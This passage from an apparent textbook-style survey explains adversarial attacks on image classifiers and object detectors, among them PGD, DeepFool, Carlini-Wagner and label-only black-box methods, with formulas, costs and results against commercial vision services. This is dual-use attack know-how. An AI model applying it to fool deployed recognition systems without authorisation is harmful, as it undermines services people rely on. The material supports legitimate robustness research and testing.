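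Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the same procedure, usually with a random start. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it a standard test of robustness. For an L∞ budget it runs as follows:

1. Shift every pixel value of x by a random amount between −ε and +ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by a step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
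4. Bring any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to the limit, and clip all values to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Start again from another random point, as often as the computing budget allows, and keep any image that the model mislabels.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to a single update, in which Π stands for the projection back into the allowed region:

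x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)))

Suppose a value started at 120, is now 127 and has a budget of 8. A step of 2 takes it to 129, and the projection returns it to 128. With an L2 budget, the projection instead scales the whole change down to length ε. For a targeted attack, the plus sign becomes a minus and t replaces y, as in FGSM. The method is called "descent" even though the untargeted attack increases the loss, because increasing a function is the same as decreasing its negative.

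Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST with ε = 0.3, and 7 or 20 steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. In each case the steps add up to more than ε, so a pixel value can move from the original to the edge of the allowed range with steps left to move back.

A gradient search that tries to increase the classifier's loss could stop at a local maximum and miss a much higher one. To see how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues took five images from each dataset and ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each image. The runs ended at many different points, which lay in nearly perpendicular directions and about as far apart as random points. Yet for any one image, the final losses were all similar, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find much higher maxima than PGD does, though they acknowledged that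 isolated higher ones might exist. The conjecture covers only changes to individual pixel values. For rotations and shifts, Engstrom and colleagues found that gradient search does get stuck at poor local maxima, and that ten random tries work better.

Most of their comparisons used networks they had trained on PGD examples, because ordinary networks fail too easily to show which attacks are stronger. FGSM alone reduced an undefended digit network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. The table gives the accuracy of the PGD-trained networks in per cent.

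| Attack | Gradients per image | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8 | 87.3 |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6 | 56.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 7 | | 50.0 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 20 | | 45.8 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2 | |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8 | |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3 | |

On CIFAR-10, testing only with FGSM would have overstated robust accuracy by more than ten points. The last two rows also show that restarts matter even when the final losses are similar, because a small difference in loss can decide the label of an image near the boundary. Aiming at a target also helped slightly. With 40 steps on MNIST, targeted PGD left accuracy at 92.7%, compared with 93.2% for untargeted PGD. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), on combining several attacks that minimise the change, uses targets in this way, with the target class only guiding the search and any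 wrong label counting as a success.

PGD is still widely used. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) treats it as the standard white-box method in its study of errors in cross-entropy gradients. The Frank–Wolfe method is an alternative that needs no projection. At each iteration it solves the linearised problem over the whole allowed region, as FGSM does, and then moves only part of the way towards the solution. Any point on the line between two allowed images is also allowed, so the search never leaves the region. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) reports that refined versions improve substantially on the basic method, especially under L1 limits, where the solution of each linearised problem changes only one pixel value.

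### The shortest way to the boundary

FGSM and PGD need a budget in advance. DeepFool, an untargeted attack designed for the L2 norm, estimates the smallest change that alters the label. For a linear classifier with two classes and a score f(x) = w · x + b, whose sign gives the label, the shortest way out is perpendicular to the boundary:

r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

If w = (3, 4) and f(x) = 0.5, then ‖w‖₂ is 5, the boundary lies 0.5/5 = 0.1 away, and the change is (−0.06, −0.08).

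With more classes there is a boundary for each wrong class k. In a linear classifier its distance is the gap between the two logits divided by how fast the gap closes as the image changes:

distance to k = |Z(x, k) − Z(x, y)| / ‖∇Z(x, k) − ∇Z(x, y)‖₂

The nearest boundary is not always that of the class with the second-highest logit. The photograph in the earlier example has logits of 4.0 for cat, 3.2 for dog and 0.5 for truck. If the gap between cat and dog closes at a rate of 4 per unit of distance, the dog boundary is 0.8/4 = 0.2 away. If the gap between cat and truck closes at a rate of 20, the truck boundary is only 3.5/20 = 0.175 away, so DeepFool moves the image toward the truck boundary.

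A network is not linear, so the step seldom lands exactly on the boundary. DeepFool therefore computes new gradients at the new point and steps again, repeating until the label changes. It then lengthens the total change by 2% to make sure the image crosses the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues usually needed fewer than three iterations. For the L∞ norm, each step raises or lowers every pixel value by the same amount, as in FGSM, but DeepFool calculates the step size separately for each image.

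The DeepFool paper measured the L2 norm of each change as a fraction of the image's L2 norm. On GoogLeNet, DeepFool's changes averaged 0.0019 and took 0.8 seconds per image, while FGSM's averaged 0.047 and took 0.08 seconds. The older method of Szegedy and colleagues found changes only slightly larger than DeepFool's but was far slower, taking more than 50 seconds per image on one CIFAR-10 network, compared with 1.1 seconds for DeepFool.

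The 25-fold gap between DeepFool and FGSM overstates how much better DeepFool is at finding small changes. The gap is measured in the L2 norm, which FGSM is not designed to minimize. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also gave FGSM one ε for the whole dataset, large enough to fool the network on 90% of images, so most images received a bigger change than they needed, while DeepFool sized each change individually. When they compared the two methods under the L∞ norm on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with the same rule for ε, DeepFool's changes were about two to three times smaller than FGSM's.

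DeepFool takes whatever change looks best at each step, so it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change overall. On ImageNet photographs, Carlini and Wagner's later L2 attack needed an average change of 0.32 to produce any wrong label, while DeepFool needed 0.91. A researcher who relied on DeepFool in 2015 would have thought the network almost three times as robust as the later attack showed it to be.

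Searching again from other starting points can tighten the estimate. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) introduces FAB, an attack that builds on DeepFool and uses random starts at half the distance from the original image to the best adversarial example found so far. Each iteration takes two forward passes and one backward pass. FAB later became part of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for measuring robust accuracy.

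### A handful of pixels

An attacker who may change only a few pixels, but each by any amount, faces an L0 limit and has to decide which pixels to use. Papernot and colleagues based the choice on the Jacobian, the table of derivatives that gives the effect of every input value on every class output. Their Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) is targeted. It gives each pixel i a score from two sums of derivatives:

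α = ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ and β = Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ

Here F is the vector of class outputs, α is how much brightening the pixel changes the target class's output, and β is how much it changes the combined output of all the other classes. The score is α · |β| if brightening the pixel raises the target's output (α > 0) and lowers the combined output of the others (β < 0), and zero otherwise.

Very few single pixels pass both conditions, so Papernot and colleagues scored pairs. In their example, one pixel has α = 5 and β = 0.1, which fails because brightening it also raises the other classes' outputs a little. Another has α = −0.5 and β = −6, which fails because brightening it lowers the target class's output. Together they have α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, so the pair passes, with a score of about 27. The attack turns the best pair fully white, excludes those two pixels from later steps and computes the Jacobian again.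 It repeats this until the network outputs the target class or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit.

Papernot and colleagues ran the attack on 30,000 handwritten digits, brightening pixels to push each digit toward each of the nine wrong classes. When the attack could change at most 14.5% of the pixels, 97.1% of the 270,000 attempts succeeded. The successful ones changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or 32 out of 784. A version that blackened pixels succeeded only 64.7% of the time. For the brightening version, "0", "8" and "9" were easy targets and "1" and "7" were the hardest, probably because they are thin and brightening can only add to a digit's strokes. The changes were visible, but 349 participants recruited online still read the digits correctly when less than 14.29% of the pixels had changed.

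The search over pairs takes a lot of computation, because a digit has about 307,000 pairs of pixels to score at every step. For an ImageNet photograph with 299 × 299 pixels and three colours, Carlini and Wagner estimated around 2³⁶ operations per step, and they recorded the attack as failing on every photograph. The score is also crude when computed from logits, because it gives equal weight to every rival class. The attack would reject a pixel if brightening it raised the target's logit by 10 and that of the least likely class by 15, even though the least likely class has no chance of being predicted.

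### A penalty on the logits

Carlini and Wagner's attack is slower than the earlier ones but usually finds smaller changes. Its main version is targeted and uses the L2 norm. Like Szegedy and colleagues, they folded the two aims of a small change and a chosen label into one function:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′, i) − Z(x′, t), −κ )

The function f measures how far the target's logit is below the highest of the others. For the cat photograph and the target "truck", it starts at 4.0 − 0.5 = 3.5. With the confidence parameter κ set to 0, f reaches its floor of zero when the logit for "truck" equals the highest of the others, and after that the optimiser can improve the objective only by making the change smaller. Raising κ to 5 lowers the floor to −5, so the optimiser keeps increasing the logit for "truck" relative to the others until it leads by 5. This requires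 a larger change but produces an example that is more likely to work on other models too.

The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If c is too small, the optimiser barely changes the image and the label stays the same. If c is too large, the optimiser reaches the target label but changes the image more than necessary. On images of digits, the attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but with larger changes. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that works, raising or lowering it after each attempt. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1 without clipping, they write the altered image as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimise w, which can take any value.

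Carlini and Wagner chose f by comparing seven candidates. When f used the gap between probabilities, the attack reached a random target on only 44% of digits. When it used the gap between logits, with everything else the same, the attack succeeded on all of them. Cross-entropy, which Szegedy and colleagues had used, also succeeded every time but produced larger changes. The reason is that softmax makes a confident network's probabilities hardly respond to small changes in the image, so the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the target class is tiny at the start. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, which is about 500,000 times larger. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large by the end. Logits change at a much steadier rate between the two images.

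Defensive distillation, proposed as a defence in 2015, trains a second network on a first network's softened probabilities. As a side effect, the logits become much larger. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, the average sum of their absolute values rose from 5.8 to 482. Softmax then gives the winning class a probability so close to 1 that the computed gradient rounds to exactly zero, and attacks that depend on that gradient cannot start. All the earlier attacks failed on these networks. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image, and the average L2 change for a random target on digits was 2.2, compared with 1.76 without the defence.

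The L0 attack runs the L2 attack repeatedly. After each run, it finds the pixel whose change contributes least to the result and permanently restores its original value, stopping when the L2 attack can no longer find an adversarial example. JSMA works in the opposite direction, starting with no changed pixels and adding them. The L∞ norm needs a different method because its gradient depends only on the largest change, so an optimiser that reduces one change lets another grow. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold τ and lower τ by a tenth whenever all changes are below it.

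The table compares average perturbation sizes on a scale of 0 to 1, or the average number of changed pixels for L0. The targets are random except in the L2 rows, where any wrong label counts as a success because DeepFool is untargeted.

| Norm | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | JSMA, from logits | 56 pixels | 58 pixels |
| L0 | Carlini and Wagner | 16 pixels | 13 pixels |
| L2 | DeepFool | 2.11 | 0.85 |
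| L2 | Carlini and Wagner | 1.36 | 0.17 |
| L∞ | Iterative FGSM | 0.19 | 0.014 |
| L∞ | Carlini and Wagner | 0.16 | 0.013 |

The gain is large for L0 and L2 but small for L∞. On CIFAR-10, when any wrong label counted as success, iterative FGSM found slightly smaller L∞ changes than Carlini and Wagner's attack, 0.0078 against 0.0092. Carlini and Wagner also claim that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel can give an ImageNet photograph any desired label. Their averages don't quite support this, since flipping that bit changes a value by one step on the 0–255 scale, while their average change is about one and a half steps (0.006) for a random target and two and a half (0.01) for the least likely class.

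When comparing objectives, they tried 20 values of c for each image and ran 10,000 optimisation steps for each value, or 200,000 gradient computations per image. Most of these steps were a precaution, since 1,000 were usually enough to come within 5% of the best result. They reported that their L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier methods, but none took more than a few minutes per image. That is fast enough for attacking a single image, but the time matters to anyone testing a model on 10,000.

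### One pattern for many images

All these attacks start afresh with each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed how to build a universal perturbation, a single pattern v for most images. The attack is untargeted and works with an L2 or L∞ limit. It starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of training images one at a time:

1. If adding v already changes the label of the image, go on to the next one.
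2. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change Δv that takes the image, with v added, across a boundary.
3. Add Δv to v and project the result back to the size limit.

The procedure makes several passes through the set and stops when v works on a chosen share of the images. A single pass may not be enough, because an addition made for one image, or the projection, can undo the effect on an earlier image. DeepFool took 0.8 seconds per image on GoogLeNet, and at that speed a pass through 10,000 images could take more than two hours.

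Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built the patterns from 10,000 training images, with an L∞ limit of 10/255, and tested them on the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set. The patterns changed the labels of 93.7% of the images for VGG-F, 93.3% for CaffeNet, 84.0% for ResNet-152 and about 78% to 79% for GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19. With an L2 limit of about 4% of an average image's L2 norm, the rates ranged from 82% to 90%. These "fooling rates" are not error rates, because they count every change of label, including changes to images the network had already mislabelled. In the DeepFool tests, GoogLeNet mislabelled 31.3% of unaltered images.

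Even a pattern built from 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels. Taking the images in a different order gave a pattern pointing in an almost unrelated direction. Most of the altered images ended up in a small number of classes, although the attack did not target any class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these classes occupy large regions of the space of images. They retrained VGG-F for five more rounds on images carrying such patterns, but a new pattern built against the retrained network still had a fooling rate of 76.2%, down from 93.7%.

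Later methods need much less computation. Instead of using DeepFool, *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) updates the pattern with gradients taken over batches of images, much as ordinary training updates a network's weights. It reports that these patterns also lower ImageNet accuracy and are much faster to compute. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2017) uses the Jacobian of a hidden layer, which describes how a small change in the image changes that layer's output. The Jacobian's leading singular vector is the direction that the layer amplifies most. Patterns computed from these directions with only 64 images changed the labels of more than 60% of a set of 50,000 images.

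### Choosing the whole ranking

Singular vectors are also at the centre of RisingAttacK, a white-box method from North Carolina State University. Its goal is stricter than the usual targeted one. In an ordered top-K attack, the attacker chooses not only the winning label but the K highest-ranked labels and their order. With K = 3, a photograph of a cat might have to come out as "truck" first, "lamp" second and "dog" third. This matters where a system displays or uses several likely labels, or where a defender checks whether the runners-up are plausible. In terms of the logits, the altered image has to satisfy

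Z(x′, t₁) > Z(x′, t₂) > … > Z(x′, t_K) > Z(x′, i) for every other class i

Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025) solve this by sequential quadratic programming in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*. As in DeepFool, each iteration replaces the logits with linear approximations, so every inequality becomes a linear condition on the change δ. The iteration then finds the smallest δ that meets all the conditions at once, which would be DeepFool's perpendicular step if there were only one condition. When there are many, the smallest δ in the L2 norm is a weighted sum of the gradients in the conditions, so the search can ignore every other direction in the image.

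Those gradients form the rows of a matrix that Paniagua and colleagues call the adversarial Jacobian. Its right singular vectors are perpendicular directions in image space that span the same space as the gradients, and each one's singular value measures how strongly a small change in that direction moves the logits in question. RisingAttacK finds the best combination of these vectors, changes the image accordingly, recomputes the Jacobian and repeats. A press release from North Carolina State University describes this as identifying the visual features in the image and working out which matter most for the attacker's goal. These "features" are patterns across pixel values and may not match parts a person would name, such as an ear or a wheel.

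Paniagua and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, with K from 1 to 30, on two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) and two vision transformers (ViT-B and DeiT-B), which split the picture into patches and relate every patch to every other. They report that it consistently outperformed the previous leading method, *QuadAttack* (2023), which also uses quadratic programming. They compared the methods using their own measure, which combines the success rate with the L1, L2 and L∞ sizes of the change, so a better score can come from more successes, smaller changes or both. All four network designs date from 2020 or earlier, but the two transformers extend the evidence well beyond the small convolutional networks on which most older attacks were first tested.

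## Attacks on a classifier whose weights are unknown

The gradient attacks need the classifier's weights, which companies that sell image recognition rarely publish. But users of these services can send them pictures and read the answers. According to *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018), one Clarifai service returned a probability, Google Cloud Vision returned scores for a few top labels, and Google Photos attached labels without scores. An attacker can also build the attack on a different model and send the target only the finished image.

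### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker who sees scores can measure the gradient instead of computing it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, raise one pixel value by a small amount h, then lower it by the same amount, and compare the results:

ĝᵢ = [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here f is the function the attacker wants to lower, and eᵢ is 1 at pixel value i and 0 everywhere else. Each estimate takes two queries. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so one full gradient requires 301,056 queries, and a 20-step PGD attack would require about 6 million.

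For f, ZOO adapts Carlini and Wagner's objective to a model that returns probabilities but no logits. The untargeted version is

f(x′) = max( log p(x′, y) − maxᵢ≠ᵧ log p(x′, i), −κ )

Replacing logits with log-probabilities does not change the margin, because under softmax the difference between two classes' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. Anyone who sees the probabilities to enough decimal places can therefore compute the margin.

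ZOO saves queries by updating 128 pixel values at a time instead of estimating the full gradient before each update. On large photographs, it also searches for a coarse pattern of 32 × 32 × 3 values and enlarges it to the size of the image. It made Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, mislabel 88.9% of 150 photographs, with at most 1,500 updates (384,000 queries) for each. The average L2 change was about three times that of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses the classifier's weights.

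Making the model output a chosen label took far more work. The researchers picked one photograph of a bagel on which the untargeted attack had failed and aimed for "grand piano", which the model had given a probability of 0.0006%. They refined the pattern in stages to 128 × 128 and concentrated on the regions that had changed most. The label switched after 15,227 updates, or about 3.9 million queries. ZOO's test changes were also very small (h = 0.0001, about a fortieth of one step on the 0–255 scale), so a service that accepts only ordinary 8-bit image files would round them away.

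Natural evolution strategies (NES), which Ilyas and colleagues adapted for this purpose, change all the pixels at once. The attacker draws random noise patterns uᵢ, adds each to the image and subtracts it, and weights the pattern by the difference in the target class's probability:

ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) Σᵢ uᵢ [p(x + σuᵢ, t) − p(x − σuᵢ, t)]

Here n is the number of patterns and σ is the size of the noise. The attacker then takes a PGD step along the signs of ĝ. Inception-v3 takes 268,203 input values, so an estimate from 25 random patterns, which requires 50 queries, is nearly perpendicular to the true gradient, with a cosine of about 0.01. But the errors point in different directions from one step to the next and mostly cancel, while the small correct part adds up. Ilyas and colleagues got 99.2% of 1,000 images classified as a randomly chosen target class with an L∞ budget of 0.05, or about 13/255.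 The median attack took 11,550 queries, enough for about 230 such estimates.

### Random search with squares

An attacker can also do without a gradient estimate. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, try random changes and keep those that help. For an L∞ budget ε, the untargeted attack works like this:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each raising or lowering every colour channel by ε at random.
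2. Pick a square at a random position and, for each colour channel, set the change inside it to +ε or −ε.
3. Query the model. Keep the new square if the margin has fallen, and otherwise restore the old values.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

On a 224 by 224 image, the squares start at 50 pixels a side and shrink to 3 after 8,000 queries. Nearly every pixel value stays at the edge of its allowed range throughout, so the total change to the image is close to the largest allowed.

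The attack uses squares because the first layer of a convolutional network slides a small square filter over the picture, and a square contains the largest number of complete filter positions of any shape with the same area. In tests on the ResNet-50 network, changing scattered pixels with independent signs took 401 queries on average, while changing squares with one sign per colour channel took 73. Vision transformers have no such sliding filter, so this reasoning gives no grounds to expect the same advantage against them.

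With a budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, the untargeted attack failed on 0.3% of images for Inception-v3 and on none for ResNet-50 or VGG-16. The attack needed a median of one query on VGG-16, so the random stripes alone were enough for at least half the images. Changes of 0.05 are visible. With a smaller budget of 4/255, which Andriushchenko and colleagues describe as imperceptible, the median for Inception-v3 rose from 24 queries to 391 and the failure rate from 0.3% to 5.4%.

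For targeted attacks, Square Attack needed cross-entropy in place of the margin loss. The paper suggests that with 1,000 classes, the highest-scoring class other than the target may keep changing, so a square that lowers one class's score undoes an earlier square's effect on another. Cross-entropy takes every class into account at once. In Carlini and Wagner's gradient-based attacks, by contrast, the logit gap worked better. With cross-entropy, the targeted Square Attack succeeded on every image under the L∞ limit, but under an L2 limit it failed on 33.5%, more often than two older methods.

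Attacks that don't use gradients can also expose weaknesses that gradient attacks miss. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit model against L∞ changes. When Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked it with L2 changes of up to 2.5, PGD, a gradient attack, reduced its accuracy to 36.0% with 100 random starts, while the gradient-free Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%. The Square Attack later became part of AutoAttack.

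### When the model hides most of its scores

Many services show only the top few labels, and a random target class is seldom among them, so the attacker has no target score to improve. Ilyas and colleagues therefore start from a photograph of the target class, which the model already labels as the attacker wants, and bring it closer to the original picture. They tighten the limit on how far any pixel value may differ from the original as much as they can while keeping the target label in the list. They then use NES to raise the target's score again, and repeat both steps.

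They used this method on Google Cloud Vision without knowing its full list of classes, and the scores it returned were not probabilities. The finished image still looked like a group of skiers, but the service's top label for it was "dog", with a score of 91%. The L∞ change was at most 0.1. This was a single demonstration, so a success rate against the service cannot be estimated from it.

If the model returns only a label and no scores, the attacker can estimate a score. Ilyas and colleagues add slight random noise to the image 50 times and count how often the model still returns the target label. An image deep inside the target class keeps the label almost every time, while one near the edge often loses it, so the count can stand in for the probability. Each estimate takes 50 queries instead of one. The table compares their attacks with the Square Attack on Inception-v3, all with an L∞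 budget of 0.05.

| What the attacker sees | Method | Goal | Success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | Square Attack | Any wrong label | 99.7% | 24 |
| All scores | Square Attack | Random target | 100% | 2,859 |
| All scores | NES | Random target | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | NES | Random target | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | NES | Random target | 90% | 2.7 million |

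The Square Attack needed about 120 times as many queries to produce a chosen label as to produce any wrong label. Hiding the last visible score, leaving only labels, multiplied the number of queries NES needed by 54, close to the 50 queries it needs for each substitute score. The label-only result comes from 100 images and the others from 1,000.

### Following the boundary with labels alone

The Boundary Attack needs only the final label and no substitute score. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, begin with a picture that already meets the attacker's goal, however different it looks, and shrink the difference from the original:

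1. For an untargeted attack, draw images of random noise until the model gives one a wrong label. For a targeted attack, take any picture that the model puts in the target class.
2. Take a small random step sideways, which keeps the distance to the original the same.
3. Query the model. If the image no longer meets the goal, discard the step and try another.
4. Otherwise, move slightly towards the original and query again, keeping the move only if the image still meets the goal.
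5. Adjust the step sizes and repeat until no further progress towards the original is possible.

The share of sideways steps that succeed shows how much the boundary between the labels curves. If the boundary were straight, about half of the steps would land on the attacker's side. If far fewer do, the boundary curves too much at that scale, and the attack shortens the step.

Against ResNet-50, the attack used about 1.2 million queries per image, most of them for the last small improvements. Carlini and Wagner's attack used 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes. The final changes to the images were no larger than those made by Carlini and Wagner's attack at its default settings, and only a little larger than DeepFool's. In one targeted example, the search started from a photograph of a Dalmatian and moved towards one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people could see only the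 cat, but the model still classified the image as a Dalmatian.

Forcing a chosen label also requires more distortion than causing any wrong label. On the VGG-19 network, the median squared change was 34 times larger for a random target label, so the change itself was about six times larger.

Brendel and colleagues also attacked two Clarifai models, one that identifies brands and one that identifies celebrities, using only the top name each model returned. These models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks. A few of the changes to the images were equally small, but most had a mean squared size at least 10,000 times larger, and some left slightly visible noise.

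Each sideways step that fails in the Boundary Attack costs a query and is then thrown away. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the failures too. Their attack also starts from a picture that meets the goal, and a search along the line to the original brings it to the boundary. Each iteration then has three steps:

1. Add B small random changes u_b, all of the same length δ, to the current image x. Record φ = +1 for each one that the model labels as the attacker wants and φ = −1 for each one that it does not. Average the changes with these signs: v = (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b) u_b.
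2. Move the image along v, away from the boundary and into the attacker's region, shortening the step if it fails to land there.
3. Draw a line from the new image to the original and find the boundary on it by repeated halving.

The average v works as a gradient because, near a straight boundary, changes that point into the attacker's region count positively and their opposites count negatively, which leaves the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Jianbo Chen and colleagues prove that the expected direction approaches that of the true gradient as δ shrinks. This holds only at the boundary. Further inside, all B queries return the same label and give no information about direction, so every iteration ends with the halving search, which takes ten queries to locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the line's length.

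*Back in Black* (2021) reports a comparison in which HopSkipJump had a smaller median change and a higher success rate than the Boundary Attack. *ADBA* (2024) claims that its label-only method clearly improves on four leading attacks across six ImageNet models. NIST (2025) says recent black-box attacks usually need fewer than 1,000 queries. This agrees with the untargeted results above, but the Square Attack needed a median of nearly 3,000 queries to produce a chosen label, even with all the scores visible.

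### Borrowing another model

A surrogate model removes most of the need for queries, but it has to resemble the target, whose training data are usually secret. Papernot and colleagues worked around this by training a surrogate on a few images that the target had labelled. They then used the surrogate's derivatives to create new images for the target to label. Repeating this gave the surrogate a growing training set near the target's decision boundaries.

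Ilyas and colleagues recount that Papernot's group successfully used substitute models to attack services from Google, Amazon and MetaMind. The Google service trained a model on whatever data the customer supplied. The researchers gave it small datasets such as MNIST, and their attack on it was untargeted. Brendel and colleagues noted in 2017 that nobody had shown the method to work on more varied images, such as those in CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

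Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues tested the same method on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to compare it with ZOO. They trained the substitute from 150 images and five rounds of added data. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on the target.

| Attack | MNIST, any wrong label | MNIST, chosen label | CIFAR-10, any wrong label | CIFAR-10, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM on the substitute | 40.6 | 7.5 | 76.1 | 11.5 |
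| Carlini and Wagner on the substitute | 33.3 | 26.7 | 25.3 | 5.3 |
| ZOO on the target itself | 100 | 98.9 | 100 | 96.8 |

The FGSM row exaggerates how much choosing a label hinders transfer, because a single gradient step often misses the chosen class even on the model it was computed for. The FGSM attack also used an L∞ change of 0.4, about 13 times the usual 8/255, so some of the 76.1% may come from damage to the image. The Carlini and Wagner row is a fairer comparison, and its gap is large on CIFAR-10 but small on MNIST. The substitute had the same architecture as the target in every case, so an attacker who had to guess the architecture would probably do worse.

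The gap between untargeted and targeted attacks is wider on ImageNet. In 2016 Liu and colleagues found that adversarial examples computed on one ImageNet model often fooled another but seldom made it predict the attacker's chosen label. They made transfer more likely by computing each image against several models at once, reasoning that a change that works on all of them depends less on the quirks of any one. Brendel and colleagues cite success rates of up to 100% for this approach in some settings. The images, made without querying Clarifai, also fooled it, but Ilyas and colleagues report that only 18% of the targeted ones transferred.

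A small example shows why the chosen label can fail to transfer. Suppose the surrogate and the target both give the earlier cat photograph the logits 4.0 for cat, 3.2 for dog and 0.5 for truck. The attacker wants "truck" and finds a change that takes the surrogate's logits to 1.6, 2.8 and 3.1. If the change moves the target's logits only half as far, they end at 2.8, 3.0 and 1.8. The target's label is now "dog", so an untargeted attack would succeed, but the targeted attack fails because the logit for truck is still 1.2 below the logit for dog.

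None of these transfer experiments includes a vision transformer, so they do not show how well adversarial examples pass between transformers and convolutional networks.

### Query limits and hidden scores

In 2019 Google's vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, estimating one gradient coordinate by coordinate for a 224 by 224 image would take nearly three hours. The Boundary Attack's 1.2 million queries would take 11 hours, and the label-only version of NES would take 25. NES with access to all the scores would finish in under seven minutes, and an untargeted Square Attack would usually finish within a second. A rate limit therefore blocks large-scale label-only attacks but barely slows an attacker who can see the scores.

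Prices have a similar effect. In 2018, Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, a typical NES attack that used scores would have cost about $22, and a label-only one about $6,500. All the query attacks described here also send bursts of nearly identical pictures, which a service could treat as fraud, as Jianbo Chen and colleagues point out.

Hiding the scores stops ZOO and the Square Attack in their original form and makes NES need far more queries, but it doesn't affect the Boundary Attack or HopSkipJump, which use only the predicted label. Randomness inside the model also hinders methods that estimate a gradient from small differences between scores, because the random variation can be larger than those differences. Brendel and colleagues expect it to hinder label-only attacks less.

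An adversarial image made on a surrogate needs only one query to the target, so limiting the query rate or hiding the scores will not stop it. Brendel and colleagues describe a defence that trains the model on adversarial examples from several other models. It held up against nearly all the entries in a 2017 competition. An attacker can still combine a surrogate with repeated queries. The Biased Boundary Attack uses a surrogate's gradient to choose which steps to try on the target, which greatly reduces the number of queries if the surrogate is similar enough to the target for its gradient to be useful.

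## What counts as success against an object detector

An attack on an object detector can add, remove, relabel or move a box, whereas an attack on a classifier can only change the image's label. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, give this complexity as one reason work on robustness has advanced more slowly for detectors than for classifiers. They also blame the lack of a standard evaluation, since researchers count successes in different ways.

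### Conditions on the final list

In the table, s is a box's confidence, τ is the confidence threshold, and θ is the IoU required for a match. The conditions apply to the boxes that remain after non-maximum suppression.

| Goal | The attack succeeds if | To get there, the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding | no box with s ≥ τ has an IoU of θ or more with the object | lowers the confidence of every candidate box on the object |
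| Appearing | a box with s ≥ τ has an IoU below θ with every real object | raises the confidence of at least one candidate on the background |
| Mislabelling | a box with s ≥ τ and an IoU of θ or more with the object has a wrong class, and no such box has the right one | raises a wrong class's score, lowers the right one's and leaves the box in place |
| Shifting or resizing | the object's box keeps its class and s ≥ τ, but its IoU with the object is below θ | raises the error in the box's coordinates, or the confidence of a badly placed candidate |
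| Flooding | the list contains at least N boxes with s ≥ τ | raises the confidence of many candidates and reduces their overlap |

The hiding condition requires that no box of any class match the object. A looser version rules out only boxes of the true class, so a pedestrian labelled "dog" counts as both hidden and mislabelled.

Training a detector usually means minimising the sum of three losses, for objectness, box coordinates and class. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses these losses to define a separate objective for each of several attack goals. To hide everything in an image, the attacker lowers the objectness loss computed as if the image contained no objects. Raising the same loss makes false objects appear. To cause mislabelling, the attacker replaces the true labels with chosen ones and lowers the full loss. Some detectors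 have no separate objectness score, so attacks on them lower the class scores or raise the background score, according to *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

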